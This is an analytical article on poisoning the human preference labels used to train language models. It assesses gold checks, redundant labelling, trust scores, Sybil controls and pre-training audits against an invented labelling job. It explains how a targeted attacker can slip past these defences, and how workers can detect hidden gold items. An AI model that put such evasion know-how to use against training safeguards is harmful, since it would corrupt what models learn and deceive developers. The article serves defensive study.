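# How well defences against poisoned training labels work: gold checks, redundant labelling, trust gating, Sybil controls and audits before training

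## How training labels are made, and how they can be poisoned

Labelling poisoning means giving wrong labels on purpose, so that a machine-learning model trained on them learns what an attacker wants. A label is a recorded judgment about an example, such as that an email is spam or that one answer is better than another. Developers collect thousands of these judgments from annotators, who may be people, accounts or programs, and then fit the model to them. Fitting does not correct false labels, because the model is scored on how well it reproduces the labels it is given.

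The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted a program that generated signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Companies that tune language models now gather feedback from many people, often through outside vendors, and any of those people could be an attacker.

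Developers defend against poisoned labels with known-answer checks, several labels per item, trust scores, limits on fake accounts and audits of the finished labels. Security catalogues rate some of these defences "high" or "medium". Whether those ratings are accurate depends mostly on how few false labels an attacker needs and whether the defences fail together.

### What a label is

A bank might train a model to sort customers' messages. An annotator reads "You charged my card twice" and picks "billing" from a list that also contains "fraud" and "other". The message and its label form one training example, and a model trained on thousands of these examples can sort new messages. An attacker who wanted a particular scam to go unnoticed would label the messages reporting it "other".

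Open questions have no fixed list of permitted answers, so developers ask annotators to compare answers instead. For example, someone asks a chatbot how to get coffee out of a wool jumper. One answer recommends cold water and mild detergent, and the other recommends boiling. The annotator records that the first is better, and this record is called a preference label.

Preference labels can train a language model in two ways. The older way goes through a reward model, a second model that takes in a question and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, give the standard form. For a question x and two answers y and z, the reward model r predicts that the annotator will prefer y with probability

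σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the cold-water answer already leads by two points, one more true label widens the gap with a force of 0.12, the probability that the reward model had assigned to the opposite choice. A false label narrows the gap with a force of 0.88, about seven times as strong, and that force is greater when the gap is wider.

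The developer then tunes the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had its labellers rank four to nine answers to each prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine answers makes 36 comparisons, all from one person's judgment in one sitting.

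Direct preference optimisation, the newer method, skips the separate reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Kusaka and colleagues note that, in theory, both methods lead to the same best model from the same labels. The developer's choice between them therefore probably matters little to an attacker who controls the labels.

Annotators can be AI models as well as people. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a public preference dataset from NVIDIA, lists earlier datasets annotated by GPT-4. Using a model saves money, but anyone who tampers with the model or its instructions can corrupt every label at once. bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that, as of October 2026, platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier were still supplying coders, lawyers and other professionals to grade outputs for companies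 including OpenAI and Meta.

### From the guidelines to the training set

Labelling starts with written guidelines. NVIDIA told its annotators to penalise answers in the wrong language and to check whether code had enough comments. OpenAI went further. Its researchers wrote the instructions, settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and screened applicants partly by how well they agreed with the researchers' own rankings, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). Whoever writes the guidelines therefore influences every honest label, and someone who secretly rewrote a paragraph could change thousands of labels without bribing anyone. Vendors do not always guard these documents well. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) describes how Business Insider found a large labelling vendor's project files in public Google Docs, some of them open to editing.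 This made tampering possible, but it is not evidence that any took place.

The next step is recruitment, which NVIDIA left to two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. It set entry requirements: a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code, and fluency for other languages. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Two kinds of attacker can get in at this stage: a person or group that secretly runs several accounts, known as Sybil accounts, and an insider at a vendor who approves them. Because vendors subcontract, the insider may work for a firm the developer has never dealt with. *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a count by SOMO, a Dutch research centre, of almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling, and of at least 30 intermediaries that between them serve five large technology firms.

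Annotators then label the answers. NVIDIA's annotators chose among six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declared both answers invalid, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. A single dishonest annotator can corrupt only the items assigned to her. A colluding group, whether one person with many accounts or many people with a plan, can corrupt several labels on the same item, which matters a great deal when labels are combined by vote. Kusaka and colleagues consider the malicious annotator, who can change the label but not the question or the answers, arguably the most realistic attacker on preference data.

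Attackers can also poison training through the items being labelled. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) distinguish attackers who control labels from those who can only submit material for others to label. In the second case, the material may teach the model something harmful even if annotators label it honestly, so defences that look for dishonest labels have little to detect.

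The vendor checks the work as it is done, commonly using items with known answers and a trust score for each labeller, according to Duan and colleagues. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which documents HelpSteer3's predecessor, reports that the vendor put every annotation through automated checks and at least two human reviews. The vendor also removed the work of annotators it deemed "untrusted" or who kept disagreeing with the rest. A dishonest reviewer could do harm at this step. Whoever writes the known answers could do it more efficiently, because a false "correct" answer makes honest annotators look unreliable and the attacker's accomplices look trustworthy.

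Aggregation combines the surviving labels into one. On NVIDIA's scale, −3 means that the first answer is much better and +3 means that the second is. Wang and colleagues collected three to five independent labels per comparison and kept the three closest to one another. They discarded the comparison if those three lay more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them. From labels of −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3, this method keeps −2, −2 and −1, whose average rounds to −2. The method works well against one annotator who disagrees with the rest. But if three colluders enter +2 and two honest annotators enter −2, it discards the honest labels.

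The finished file then goes to the developer. Anyone with write access to it between aggregation and training can change labels that have already passed every check on annotators. A vendor insider with this access is in a much stronger position than one who can only let accounts in.

### Careless workers, crude attackers and targeted ones

Most wrong labels are not attempts to poison a model. Futurism, drawing on internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., reported that contributors to a Scale AI programme for Google submitted gibberish, wrong information and GPT-generated text between March 2023 and April 2024, and that many still got paid. Some of this was fraud, but the spammers wanted wages, not influence over what Google's model learned. Working conditions also contribute to wrong labels. One contractor told bianet that her client slashed the time for each task and withheld pay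 for work that ran over.

Careless errors tend to scatter and poisoned labels tend to point one way, but well-meaning annotators can also err in one direction, so a lopsided pattern is weak evidence of an attack. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two preference datasets and found that annotators' inconsistency was systematic and directional, with no malice involved. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Discarding suspicious annotators can therefore change what a model learns even when all of them meant well.

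Attackers differ mainly in how much they try to spoil. A crude attacker mislabels items across the whole job. Vassilev and colleagues class this as availability poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything, and observe that ordinary performance measures usually reveal it. It can also require a large share of false labels. A targeted attacker labels honestly except on a chosen group of items, the target slice, so that the model goes wrong on one subject and stays good at the rest. Most research on targeted poisoning concerns attackers who cannot set labels, because the attack is so simple for those who can that researchers find little in it to study.

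Either kind of attacker may also be adaptive, which means they know the defence and adjust to it. An annotator who has worked on a platform for a few months will have seen a good part of its quality control, so it seems unwise to assume that an attacker knows much less.

### The five defences

AATMF's *Annotation Quality Attacks*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers all five of the usual defences. In the order in which they tend to meet a label, they are:

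1. Sybil and collusion controls limit how many accounts one person or group can run, and look for annotators who agree with each other suspiciously often. They start at recruitment and continue while the work goes on.
2. Gold checks slip items with known correct labels (gold items, which together make up the gold set) into the ordinary work and count the misses. They run during labelling, and they need independent verification: people who neither wrote the gold labels nor belong to the pool under test should confirm them.
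3. Trust gating scores annotators on their past work and uses the score to admit, weight or exclude them. It acts at recruitment and again at aggregation.
4. Redundant labelling gives the same item to several annotators, and an aggregation rule such as a majority vote turns their labels into one. It spans the labelling and aggregation steps.
5. A pre-training audit checks the finished labels before the developer trains a model on them. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with "pretraining", the early stage in which a language model learns from web text.

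None of these defences protects the guidelines, and only the audit comes late enough to catch an insider who edits the finished file. The residual risk is the risk from attacks that get past every defence, measured by how likely they are and how much harm they would do.

### An invented labelling job

To compare the defences, suppose a developer hires 100 annotators to label 10,000 preference comparisons. Each comparison goes to five annotators at random, which makes 50,000 labels, or 500 per annotator. Every comparison has a right answer, which an honest annotator chooses 90% of the time, and annotators' errors are independent. The target slice holds 200 of the comparisons, such as all the questions about whether one manufacturer's heaters are safe to leave on overnight. The targeted attacker gives the wrong answer to every comparison in the slice and otherwise labels like an honest annotator.

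The dataset is a realistic size, but 100 annotators is a small workforce. *HelpSteer2* covers 10,681 prompts, with up to five annotators for each sample, and drew on about 1,000 people. The published part of HelpSteer3 averages between 19 and 32 labels per annotator. One attacker among 100 can therefore poison more labels than one attacker in either of those projects.

The 90% figure is somewhat generous. Two annotators who are each right 90% of the time on a two-way choice will agree on 82% of items (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which under the same assumptions corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%. Wang and colleagues report higher agreement, 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they credit it partly to having first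 removed outliers and high-disagreement items, so it is weak evidence about raw labels. Noisier honest annotators would make every attacker harder to spot. The assumption that a right answer always exists also helps the defender.

If five of 100 annotators label each comparison, a lone attacker can expect to see 10 of the 200 slice items. (With 1,000 annotators, he would see one.) He mislabels those 10 and makes about 49 honest mistakes on his other 490 items, which brings his total to 59 wrong labels out of 500. An honest annotator would have 50, and an attacker who answered at random would have 250. About one honest annotator in ten makes 59 or more mistakes by chance, so about ten honest annotators in this pool would have a record at least as bad as the attacker's.

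## What the published ratings say and what they rest on

A developer worried about that lone attacker can look up grades for most of the five defences in the Adversarial AI Threat Modeling Framework (AATMF), a catalogue that Kai Aizen and Avraham Shemesh publish through SnailSploit. AATMF's *Why it exists* describes SnailSploit as a small, independent research group with no vendor behind it. The catalogue's third version, from 2026, covers 240 attack techniques. An entry gives the attack a risk score, lists ways to detect it, and marks each mitigation HIGH or MEDIUM.

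### Grades for the five defences

Under "Annotation Quality Attacks", AATMF rates three defences HIGH: independently verified gold sets, redundant labelling with robust aggregation (combining labels in a way that limits the influence of a few extreme ones), and trust scoring with gating. It rates Sybil and collusion controls MEDIUM. Analysis of the labels before training appears only in the list of detection methods, which AATMF does not rate.

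Two other entries, both from AATMF, cover much of the same ground. *Annotation Manipulation* deals with corrupted labelling of any kind, and *Feedback Loop Manipulation* deals with people who skew the votes and ratings a model learns from, including bribed raters.

| Defence | Annotation quality | Annotation manipulation | Feedback manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold checks | HIGH | HIGH, for quality checks that are denser on safety tasks | HIGH |
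| Redundant labelling and aggregation | HIGH | HIGH, for independent teams with overlapping work | HIGH, for medians, trimmed averages and outlier removal |
| Scoring individual annotators | HIGH, for trust scores and gating | MEDIUM, for behavioural profiling | HIGH, for weighting by trust |
| Sybil and collusion controls | MEDIUM | MEDIUM, for cryptographic identity checks | MEDIUM |
| Pre-training audit | Listed, no grade | Not listed | Listed, no grade |

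The grades mostly agree, except on scoring individual annotators. Trust scores are rated HIGH and behavioural profiling MEDIUM, although both involve keeping a record of each annotator and acting when it looks wrong. AATMF gives no reason for the difference. It may be that a trust score can rest on known answers, while a profile may rest on weaker signs, such as an odd pattern of labels. However, the entry that rates trust scores HIGH also recommends comparing each annotator's label pattern with those of their peers, which is close to profiling.

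Some of the HIGH grades are conditional. Gold sets are rated HIGH only if someone independent has verified them, so the grade doesn't apply to a vendor that writes its own gold items and never has anyone check them. Redundant labelling is rated HIGH only with robust aggregation, which is an easier condition to meet. With five labels and two options, as in the invented job, the median label is the majority's choice, so an ordinary majority vote qualifies.

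The audit before training probably has no grade because it was listed as a detection method rather than a mitigation, so it would be a mistake to read the blank as a low mark. Gold questions appear in both lists and are graded as a mitigation. The entry on pre-training analysis includes quarantining suspicious contributions, which seems as much a mitigation as any of the graded measures.

The meaning of HIGH is harder to establish. It could mean that the defence stops most attacks, that it greatly reduces the damage, or that a developer should adopt it first. A defence can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. One that stops nearly every crude attacker but hardly any targeted ones would deserve HIGH from someone who expects clumsy sabotage, and a much lower rating from someone worried about the heater questions.

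AATMF's *Foundations*, the volume on method, defines HIGH only as a band of risk scores for attacks, so the same page can use HIGH for both a high-risk attack and a highly rated defence. AATMF's *Operations*, the volume on defending systems, lists controls against each family of attacks without grading them. Neither volume defines the grades for mitigations, and none of the three entries cites a trial, a dataset or an incident to support its grades. The grades look like the founders' professional judgement, which may be good, but readers can't check it.

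The operations volume calls for layered defence on the grounds that no single control is sufficient, so HIGH cannot mean "enough on its own". Its table of response times is less helpful. Alerts about poisoned training data need an analyst within an hour, while alerts about attacks on human workflows need only a weekly review of trends. AATMF lists "Annotation Manipulation" under the first heading and "Annotation Quality Attacks" under the second, so a single bribed annotator could call for either response.

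### The risk formula

AATMF also has a formula for how dangerous an attack is:

Risk = (L × I × E) / 6 × (D / 6) × R × C

The first five factors run from 1 to 5, and the last from 0.5 to 2:

- L is likelihood, the probability that the attack succeeds.
- I is impact, the severity of a successful attack.
- E is exploitability, how easy the attack is to carry out.
- D is detectability, which runs backwards from its name: 5 means nearly invisible.
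- R is recoverability, which also runs backwards: 5 means that the damage is permanent.
- C is a cost factor. AATMF's foundations volume defines it as the economic impact of the attack, but AATMF's description of the project defines it as how cheap the attack is to mount.

Take the attacker who mislabels questions about leaving heaters on overnight. A reasonable assessor might choose L = 3 (a known technique that takes moderate skill), I = 5 (possible physical harm), E = 4 (easy), D = 4 (hard to detect), R = 3 (someone must investigate and repair the damage by hand) and C = 1.5 (significant financial damage). The score is

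(3 × 5 × 4) / 6 × (4 / 6) × 3 × 1.5 = 30.

That score falls in the lowest of five bands, which runs from 0 to 99 and requires no action. Even with every factor at its maximum, the formula gives about 174, which is Medium. High starts at 200 and Critical at 250, so no attack can be rated High or Critical.

Yet the three entries on annotation and feedback score 225, 230 and 240, and AATMF's *Insider Threat Recruitment*, which covers annotators and reviewers who turn against their employer while staying within their normal permissions, scores 260. The printed formula cannot produce any of these numbers. AATMF's online calculator uses the same formula and returns 6.8 when the first five factors are at 3 and the cost factor is at 1. The entries give only totals, not the six factor values, so it is hard to tell whether the formula is missing something or SnailSploit arrived at the published scores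 some other way.

A more basic problem for judging defences is that none of the six factors represents a defence the developer has put in place. The heater attack scores 30 whether the developer has all five defences or none. AATMF's template for reporting a vulnerability has the same gap, with a heading for mitigation but none for the risk that remains afterwards.

Neither the formula nor the grades can give a developer the residual risk after she adds a defence. She could score the attack again, since the foundations volume accepts that scores depend on context. However, AATMF has no rule for how far a HIGH defence should change any factor, so she would have to guess. If she added gold checks and lowered D from 4 to 2, for example, the score would halve to 15 whether the checks caught 5% or 95% of the false heater labels.

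### A rubric with stated criteria

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Scoring Rubric* also has three grades (minimal, partial and significant), but it sets out what an assessor should look at before choosing one. The centre, which is run by the US non-profit MITRE, wrote it to grade the security features of products such as Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services against ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems.

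Each feature gets separate grades for protecting against an attack, detecting it and responding to it. Assessors consider coverage (how much of the attack's known behaviour the feature deals with), timing (whether it works in real time or every few hours or days) and, for detection, accuracy (how often it raises false alarms or misses real attacks). A feature with low coverage is graded "minimal", however well it does on the other criteria. To be graded "significant" for detection, a feature needs high coverage, few false alarms or missed attacks, and results within seconds or minutes.

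Coverage and accuracy transfer well to labelling. An assessor grading gold checks would have to find out whether the gold set included any heater questions (coverage) and how many honest annotators it would flag (accuracy). AATMF's HIGH rating requires neither answer. Timing transfers badly because a false label does nothing until training starts, whereas an intruder can do a lot of damage in an hour. An audit run once, the day before training, is early enough to stop any false label, but the rubric would still rate it no higher than partial for being slow.

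The rubric has no numbers for "high" coverage or "low" error rates, and assessors decide for themselves how much to lower a grade when a feature handles only some variants of an attack. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree, though they would be able to work out what they disagreed about.

### What NIST, OWASP and MITRE say about limits

The official and community guidance on poisoning is more pessimistic than AATMF's grades, and it does not grade the five defences. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite an impossibility result for defences against poisoning of a whole subpopulation, which is roughly what a target slice is. They suggest access controls, records of where data came from, and data sanitisation, which means finding and removing poisoned examples before training. Against backdoors, a related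 kind of poisoning in which a hidden pattern triggers the bad behaviour, they observe that sanitisation works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data and less well when the attack is stealthy. In the invented job, the lone attacker supplies ten labels in the heater slice, or 0.02% of the 50,000 total.

OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a guide to AI security from a non-profit software security community, has more practical advice on screening data. It recommends setting one threshold for deleting examples that look very odd and another for sending moderately odd ones to a person, and testing the screen on datasets known to contain poison. It also warns that a strict screen removes rare but valid examples, which can make the model less accurate, and that a skilled attacker can make poisoned examples blend in with normal ones. The heater attacker can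 do this easily, because the questions and answers are genuine and only his choice between the answers is false.

According to OWASP, the residual risk from suppliers of data and models depends on how many suppliers there are, how far the developer can trust them, how thoroughly she checks where their data came from, how well she protects it against tampering, and how fast she can respond to a problem. These are sensible things to ask a labelling vendor about, but OWASP does not turn them into a score.

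In *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report on securing systems that use AI, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) come closest to stating a residual risk for each threat. They write that an organisation must accept that risk, transfer it, ignore it or manage it in some other way, such as insurance. For poisoned data, they recommend cleaning and validating everything before use, but warn that the "ground truth" the developer validates against could itself be incomplete or unrepresentative. A gold set is this kind of ground truth. They also write that controls make sabotage by insiders harder to commit and easier to spot but cannot remove the risk.

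These warnings are useful, and the one about ground truth deserves more attention than it gets. But they do not include probabilities or sizes of loss, so a developer cannot use them to choose between a second gold set and a sixth annotator per item. They also do not independently support AATMF's HIGH grades. If anything, NIST's distinction between large and stealthy attacks suggests that a single grade for both will be misleading about at least one.

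### Whether coarse grades are good enough

AATMF's grades take a minute to read, which helps someone who must sign a labelling contract soon and cannot wait for a trial. Its catalogue of 240 techniques could not exist if every mitigation had to be tested experimentally first. *Adversarial AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2026), the catalogue's front page, presents comparability as a selling point, since one score lets a security chief rank very different attacks and report to the board. The graders may also know things that experiments miss. The foundations volume credits Aizen with 23 published software vulnerabilities, and someone with that record has probably thought hard about how attackers behave.

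Measured results also have problems. Vassilev and colleagues complain that papers in this field are routinely impossible to compare because they rest on different assumptions and methods. A figure from an experiment on images might mislead a developer buying preference labels more than a "HIGH" rating would. Real incidents are little help, because the poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues list (Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal) all came through material sent in by outsiders, not hired annotators. With so few cases to learn from, some reliance on judgement is unavoidable.

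No evidence could show that AATMF's grades are wrong. If a targeted attacker got past a defence graded HIGH, SnailSploit could reply that the defence still stops most attackers, or that the developer had implemented it badly, and both replies would be consistent with the grade. Developers also can't add the grades up to estimate the total risk. Three HIGHs and a MEDIUM might leave almost no risk, or they might leave one serious weakness that all four defences share. A developer who sees three HIGHs could understandably assume that no more protection is needed.

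The grades are a reasonable list of what to set up first, but no published evidence supports using them as estimates of how much poison each defence keeps out of a model.

### What a tested rating would report

A better rating would need an experiment in which the testers know every right answer and plant the attackers themselves. They would run the labelling job with and without the defence, train a model on each set of labels, and report five results.

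The most direct measure is the share of final labels that are still wrong after the defence has been applied. Testers should report it for the whole job and for the target slice, because the overall figure can hide an attack completely. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 final labels, or 1%, are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, about two of them fall among the 200 heater comparisons, but if they all fall there, half of that slice is wrong and the overall error is still 1%. Honest mistakes also cause some of the error, so testers need a run with no attacker for comparison.

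Wrong labels matter only if the model learns from them, so the second result is attack success in the trained model:

attack success = (share of new slice questions on which the poisoned model gives the attacker's answer) − (the same share for a model trained on clean labels).

If the clean model wrongly approves of leaving a heater on in 4% of new questions and the poisoned model does so in 40%, attack success is 36 percentage points. Testers should measure this in the finished language model, because customers use that model directly. A distorted reward model is a bad sign, but they never interact with it. Testers can't infer attack success from label error, since 20 false labels might have little effect on a model or might teach it a general rule.

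Any defence that excludes people will exclude some honest ones, and its rating should include how many. If the developer in the invented job could see every mistake and dismissed anyone with 59 or more, the attacker's expected total, she would catch him about half the time. But she would always lose the ten or so honest annotators with records as bad as his, so roughly 19 out of 20 people dismissed would be innocent. Dismissing them is unfair and can also change the majority verdicts, as it did in the data that Ghafouri and colleagues examined.

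The testers should work out costs separately for each side. Collecting five labels per comparison instead of one means 40,000 extra labels, or $20,000 at an invented price of 50 cents each, not counting the delay. The attacker must open accounts and do enough honest work to keep them in good standing, but he may be paid for some of this. At the same price, the lone attacker earns $250 for his 500 labels, so the developer is paying for the work that hides his attack. AATMF's single cost factor cannot represent both sides' costs, whichever of its two definitions is right.

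All four of these results depend on how hard the planted attackers try, so the fifth is the result against an adaptive attacker. The testers would describe the defence, including its cut-offs, to the people playing the attacker, give them time to adjust, and report the worst outcome. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, because new defences often look very powerful and then fail quickly against unforeseen attacks. Even this testing would not be conclusive, because a real attacker may think of something cleverer than the testers did. OWASP gives this warning about a related defence, the deliberate distortion of training data. The measured attack success is therefore a minimum, and a rating should state how long the attackers had, what they knew and when the test took place.

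## The case for gold checks, and what gets past them

A gold check can expose liars even when they outnumber the honest annotators, which a majority vote cannot do. But it depends on the gold answers being correct, and it stops working once annotators can tell which items are gold.

### How gold items work

Someone the developer trusts writes or chooses the gold items, and the labelling platform leaves them unmarked. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the default settings at Figure Eight (formerly CrowdFlower). New workers took a quiz of ten gold items, then worked through pages of ten items with one gold item per page. They had to get 70% of their gold items right to stay on the job.

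Good gold items have one clear answer, look like the rest of the work and rarely repeat. Their correct answers should also be spread evenly across the options, since annotators who keep seeing gold items where the first option is correct may start to favour it. These requirements make gold items expensive to produce, so developers tend to write few of them.

Preference labels are harder to test because people can reasonably prefer different answers. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recommend gold comparisons where the better answer is nearly certain, and used a reward model to select theirs. In experiments on Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants, these comparisons were better than ordinary attention checks at revealing how participants were working.

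A developer can also use gold scores to set pay. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes a scheme in which each correct gold answer multiplies the payment and each skipped gold question reduces it, so an annotator earns most by answering the questions she knows and skipping the rest.

Gold checks can also help workers improve. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) had workers draw boxes around faces in photographs and tried five ways of improving the results, including bonuses and splitting up the task. The only one that helped was telling workers how they had done on gold items as they went along. A refined version, with warnings and bonuses tied to the scores, made the boxes 7.5% more accurate than they were without visible gold.

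### Why a little trusted checking goes a long way

The best theoretical argument for trusted checks is in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016). In the simplest version of its model, n raters judge the quality of n items, and each rater sees a random selection. At least a fraction α of the raters are reliable, meaning their ratings match the manager's on average and their errors are independent. The others can do anything, including collude. They can also outnumber the reliable raters and know exactly how those raters behave.

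The manager wants to pick out the best fraction β of the items. She will accept a set whose average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most ε below that of the true best set. Once the crowd has finished, she rates a few random items herself. She succeeds with a probability of at least 99% if the numbers of ratings are at least of the following order:

- each rater: 1 / (βα³ε⁴)
- the manager: log(1 / (αβε)) / (βε²)

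Neither expression contains n, so the manager has no more checking to do for a million raters than for a thousand. Reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they form a cluster of at least αn people. There can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size, or five if a fifth of the raters are reliable. The manager can compare each large cluster with her own ratings and keep the one that matches best. As with an opinion poll, the sample she needs depends on how precise she wants to be, not on the size of the population.

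Finding the clusters is the difficult part, because most pairs of raters have no items in common. The algorithm looks for a simple overall pattern that would explain the scattered ratings, and it limits how far dishonest raters can distort that pattern.

The manager must rate some items herself if fewer than half of the raters are reliable. The dishonest majority could otherwise behave just like the reliable raters but with the items shuffled, praising the wrong ones with the same consistency. A few trusted ratings would be enough to tell which group was honest, but collecting more untrusted ratings wouldn't help.

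The work of Steinhardt and colleagues supports gold checks only indirectly, because it does not assume a gold set. They call gold sets "overly constraining" because many tasks have several equally good answers. Their manager rates items after everyone else has finished, so dishonest raters cannot know in advance which items she will check. A gold set, by contrast, has to exist before the work starts, and it offers protection only while it stays secret.

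The theorem is also weak against targeted attacks because ε limits average quality. To apply it to the invented job, count each of the 20,000 answers as an item, with the better half as the good ones (β = 0.5), and let 99 of the 100 annotators be reliable. The theorem leaves out a constant, so setting that constant to 1 gives only a rough idea. With ε = 0.1, the developer would need to rate about 600 answers, which is manageable. Each annotator would need to rate about 21,000, which is more than the job contains, and the requirement rises further when items outnumber annotators. (Steinhardt and colleagues think their figure for raters is probably higher than it needs to be.)

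However, an attacker could reverse all 200 heater comparisons and lower the average quality by only 0.02. To rule that out, the developer would need ε below 0.02, and she would have to provide about 23,000 ratings herself, so she might as well label the whole job.

*Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) takes a different approach and reaches a similar conclusion about small amounts of checking. Its scheme puts a supervisor at the top of a hierarchy of workers and gives workers at every level a reason to be truthful. This should work on people who want to be paid. The lone attacker in the invented job earns $250 for his labels, so he can afford to ignore the incentive if the poisoned model is worth more than that to him.

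### How many gold items are enough

Every gold answer tells the developer something about the annotator and nothing new about the data. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (2013), worked out the best balance for jobs where people estimate numbers, such as prices. Their basic model gives each worker a constant personal bias, such as always guessing too low, plus random noise with variance σ². The developer estimates each bias from k gold items, subtracts it from the worker's other answers, and averages what is left. The expected squared error is

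(σ² / r) × (1 + 1/k),

where r is the number of workers who answer each ordinary item. If each worker answers ℓ items in total, then r is proportional to ℓ − k. More gold therefore improves the second factor and worsens the first. The best k is roughly the square root of ℓ.

Suppose each annotator in the invented job answers 25 gold items on top of the 500 ordinary ones. The square root of 525 is about 23, so 25 is close to the recommended number. The exact number doesn't matter much, since using only five gold items would raise the error by about 11%, and using 100 by about 14%.

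A developer needs fewer gold items if she also judges workers by how well they agree with one another. In very large jobs that fit the statistical model of the workers, one gold item per worker can be enough. But when Liu, Steyvers and Ihler fitted a model that wrongly assumed workers had no personal bias, this method needed almost half of all answers to be gold, and it still did worse than scoring workers on gold alone. Some gold is also worth keeping to catch errors that workers share. In the same researchers' data, all 155 students who estimated the prices of household goods tended to guess too low, an error that a few known prices could reveal but agreement among the students could not.

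*Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated yes-or-no labelling by 31 workers of very mixed ability, each tested on ten gold items. Choosing fewer than ten good workers gave better results than spending the whole budget on the highest scorers, and the choices improved with more gold items.

All of this concerns honest mistakes, but Liu, Cai and colleagues study annotators who choose how hard to work, knowing that their bonus depends on a test of their gold answers. The developer cannot see their effort, and the resulting loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items. Going from 25 gold items to 100 would still leave about 42% of that loss. A targeted attacker is a worse problem than a lazy annotator, because he works hard on nearly everything and has no constant bias to measure.

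### Twenty-five gold items in the invented job

If the developer sets a pass mark of 20 out of 25 gold checks and discards the work of anyone who scores lower, an honest annotator who is right 90% of the time has about a 3% chance of failing. Someone who flips half of all their answers is right only half the time, and has about a 0.2% chance of passing.

The targeted attacker flips only his heater answers. If the developer draws the gold items at random from the same mix of subjects as the job, each has a 2% chance of being about heaters. The chance that he meets none is 0.98 to the power 25, or about 60%. Even if he meets one or two, he can usually get them wrong and still pass.

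The developer can improve her chances by putting ten of each annotator's 25 gold items in the heater slice.

| Annotator | Passes with gold placed at random | Passes with ten gold items in the slice |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 97% | 97% |
| Flips half of all answers | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Flips one answer in ten | 71% | 71% |
| Flips every slice answer | 93% | 0% |
| Flips half of slice answers | 95% | 31% |

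The attacker who flips every slice answer now misses ten gold items and can score at most 15. Six gold items in the slice would be enough to guarantee that he fails. An adaptive attacker could flip only half his heater answers, which gives him a 31% chance of passing but halves the number of deliberate false labels. Instead of relying on the overall score alone, the developer can also fail anyone who misses more than three of the ten heater items. This lowers the adaptive attacker's chance of passing to about 15% and raises the failure rate for honest labellers only from 3% to 4%.

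Ipeirotis (2011) gave a real example of why overall scores mislead. One worker sorting websites into categories marked almost everything as category G, and so was right on 99.9% of the sites in G and wrong on 99.2% of those in category X. If 98% of the gold items had been in G, that worker would have scored about 98%. The worker was probably just lazy, but deliberate mislabelling of this kind would have the same effect on a gold check.

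The developer can place gold checks in the targeted slice only if she guesses which slice that is. She can make a sensible guess about physical dangers such as heaters. It's much harder to guess that someone wants a chatbot to favour a particular mortgage lender or to get one historical dispute wrong.

She could put three gold items in each of the job's 50 slices of 200 comparisons, for a total of 150 per annotator. If she failed anyone who missed all three in any slice, she would catch an attacker who flipped every answer in one slice, but she would also lose about 5% of her honest annotators. Wages for gold answers would rise from $1,250 to $7,500. She would also be assuming that the attacker's target matches one of her slices, but he could instead choose questions that mention a certain brand, whatever the subject.

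### When annotators work out which items are gold

Gold items tend to repeat more often than ordinary ones, because the developer has few of them and has to test every worker. Checco and colleagues showed that this repetition can reveal which items are gold. They designed a browser plug-in that pools anonymous records of the questions workers have seen and marks those that come up unusually often as probably gold. It also recognises near-copies, so slightly rewording a gold item doesn't do much to hide it.

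They tested the idea on records from two real jobs in which workers classified sentences from political texts. In the first, 336 workers made 29,594 judgments, and 12.4% of the questions were gold, which is unusually high. In the second, 230 workers made 76,183 judgments, and 4.3% of the questions were gold. The researchers replayed both jobs as if every worker used the plug-in, answered the marked questions normally and guessed at random on the rest.

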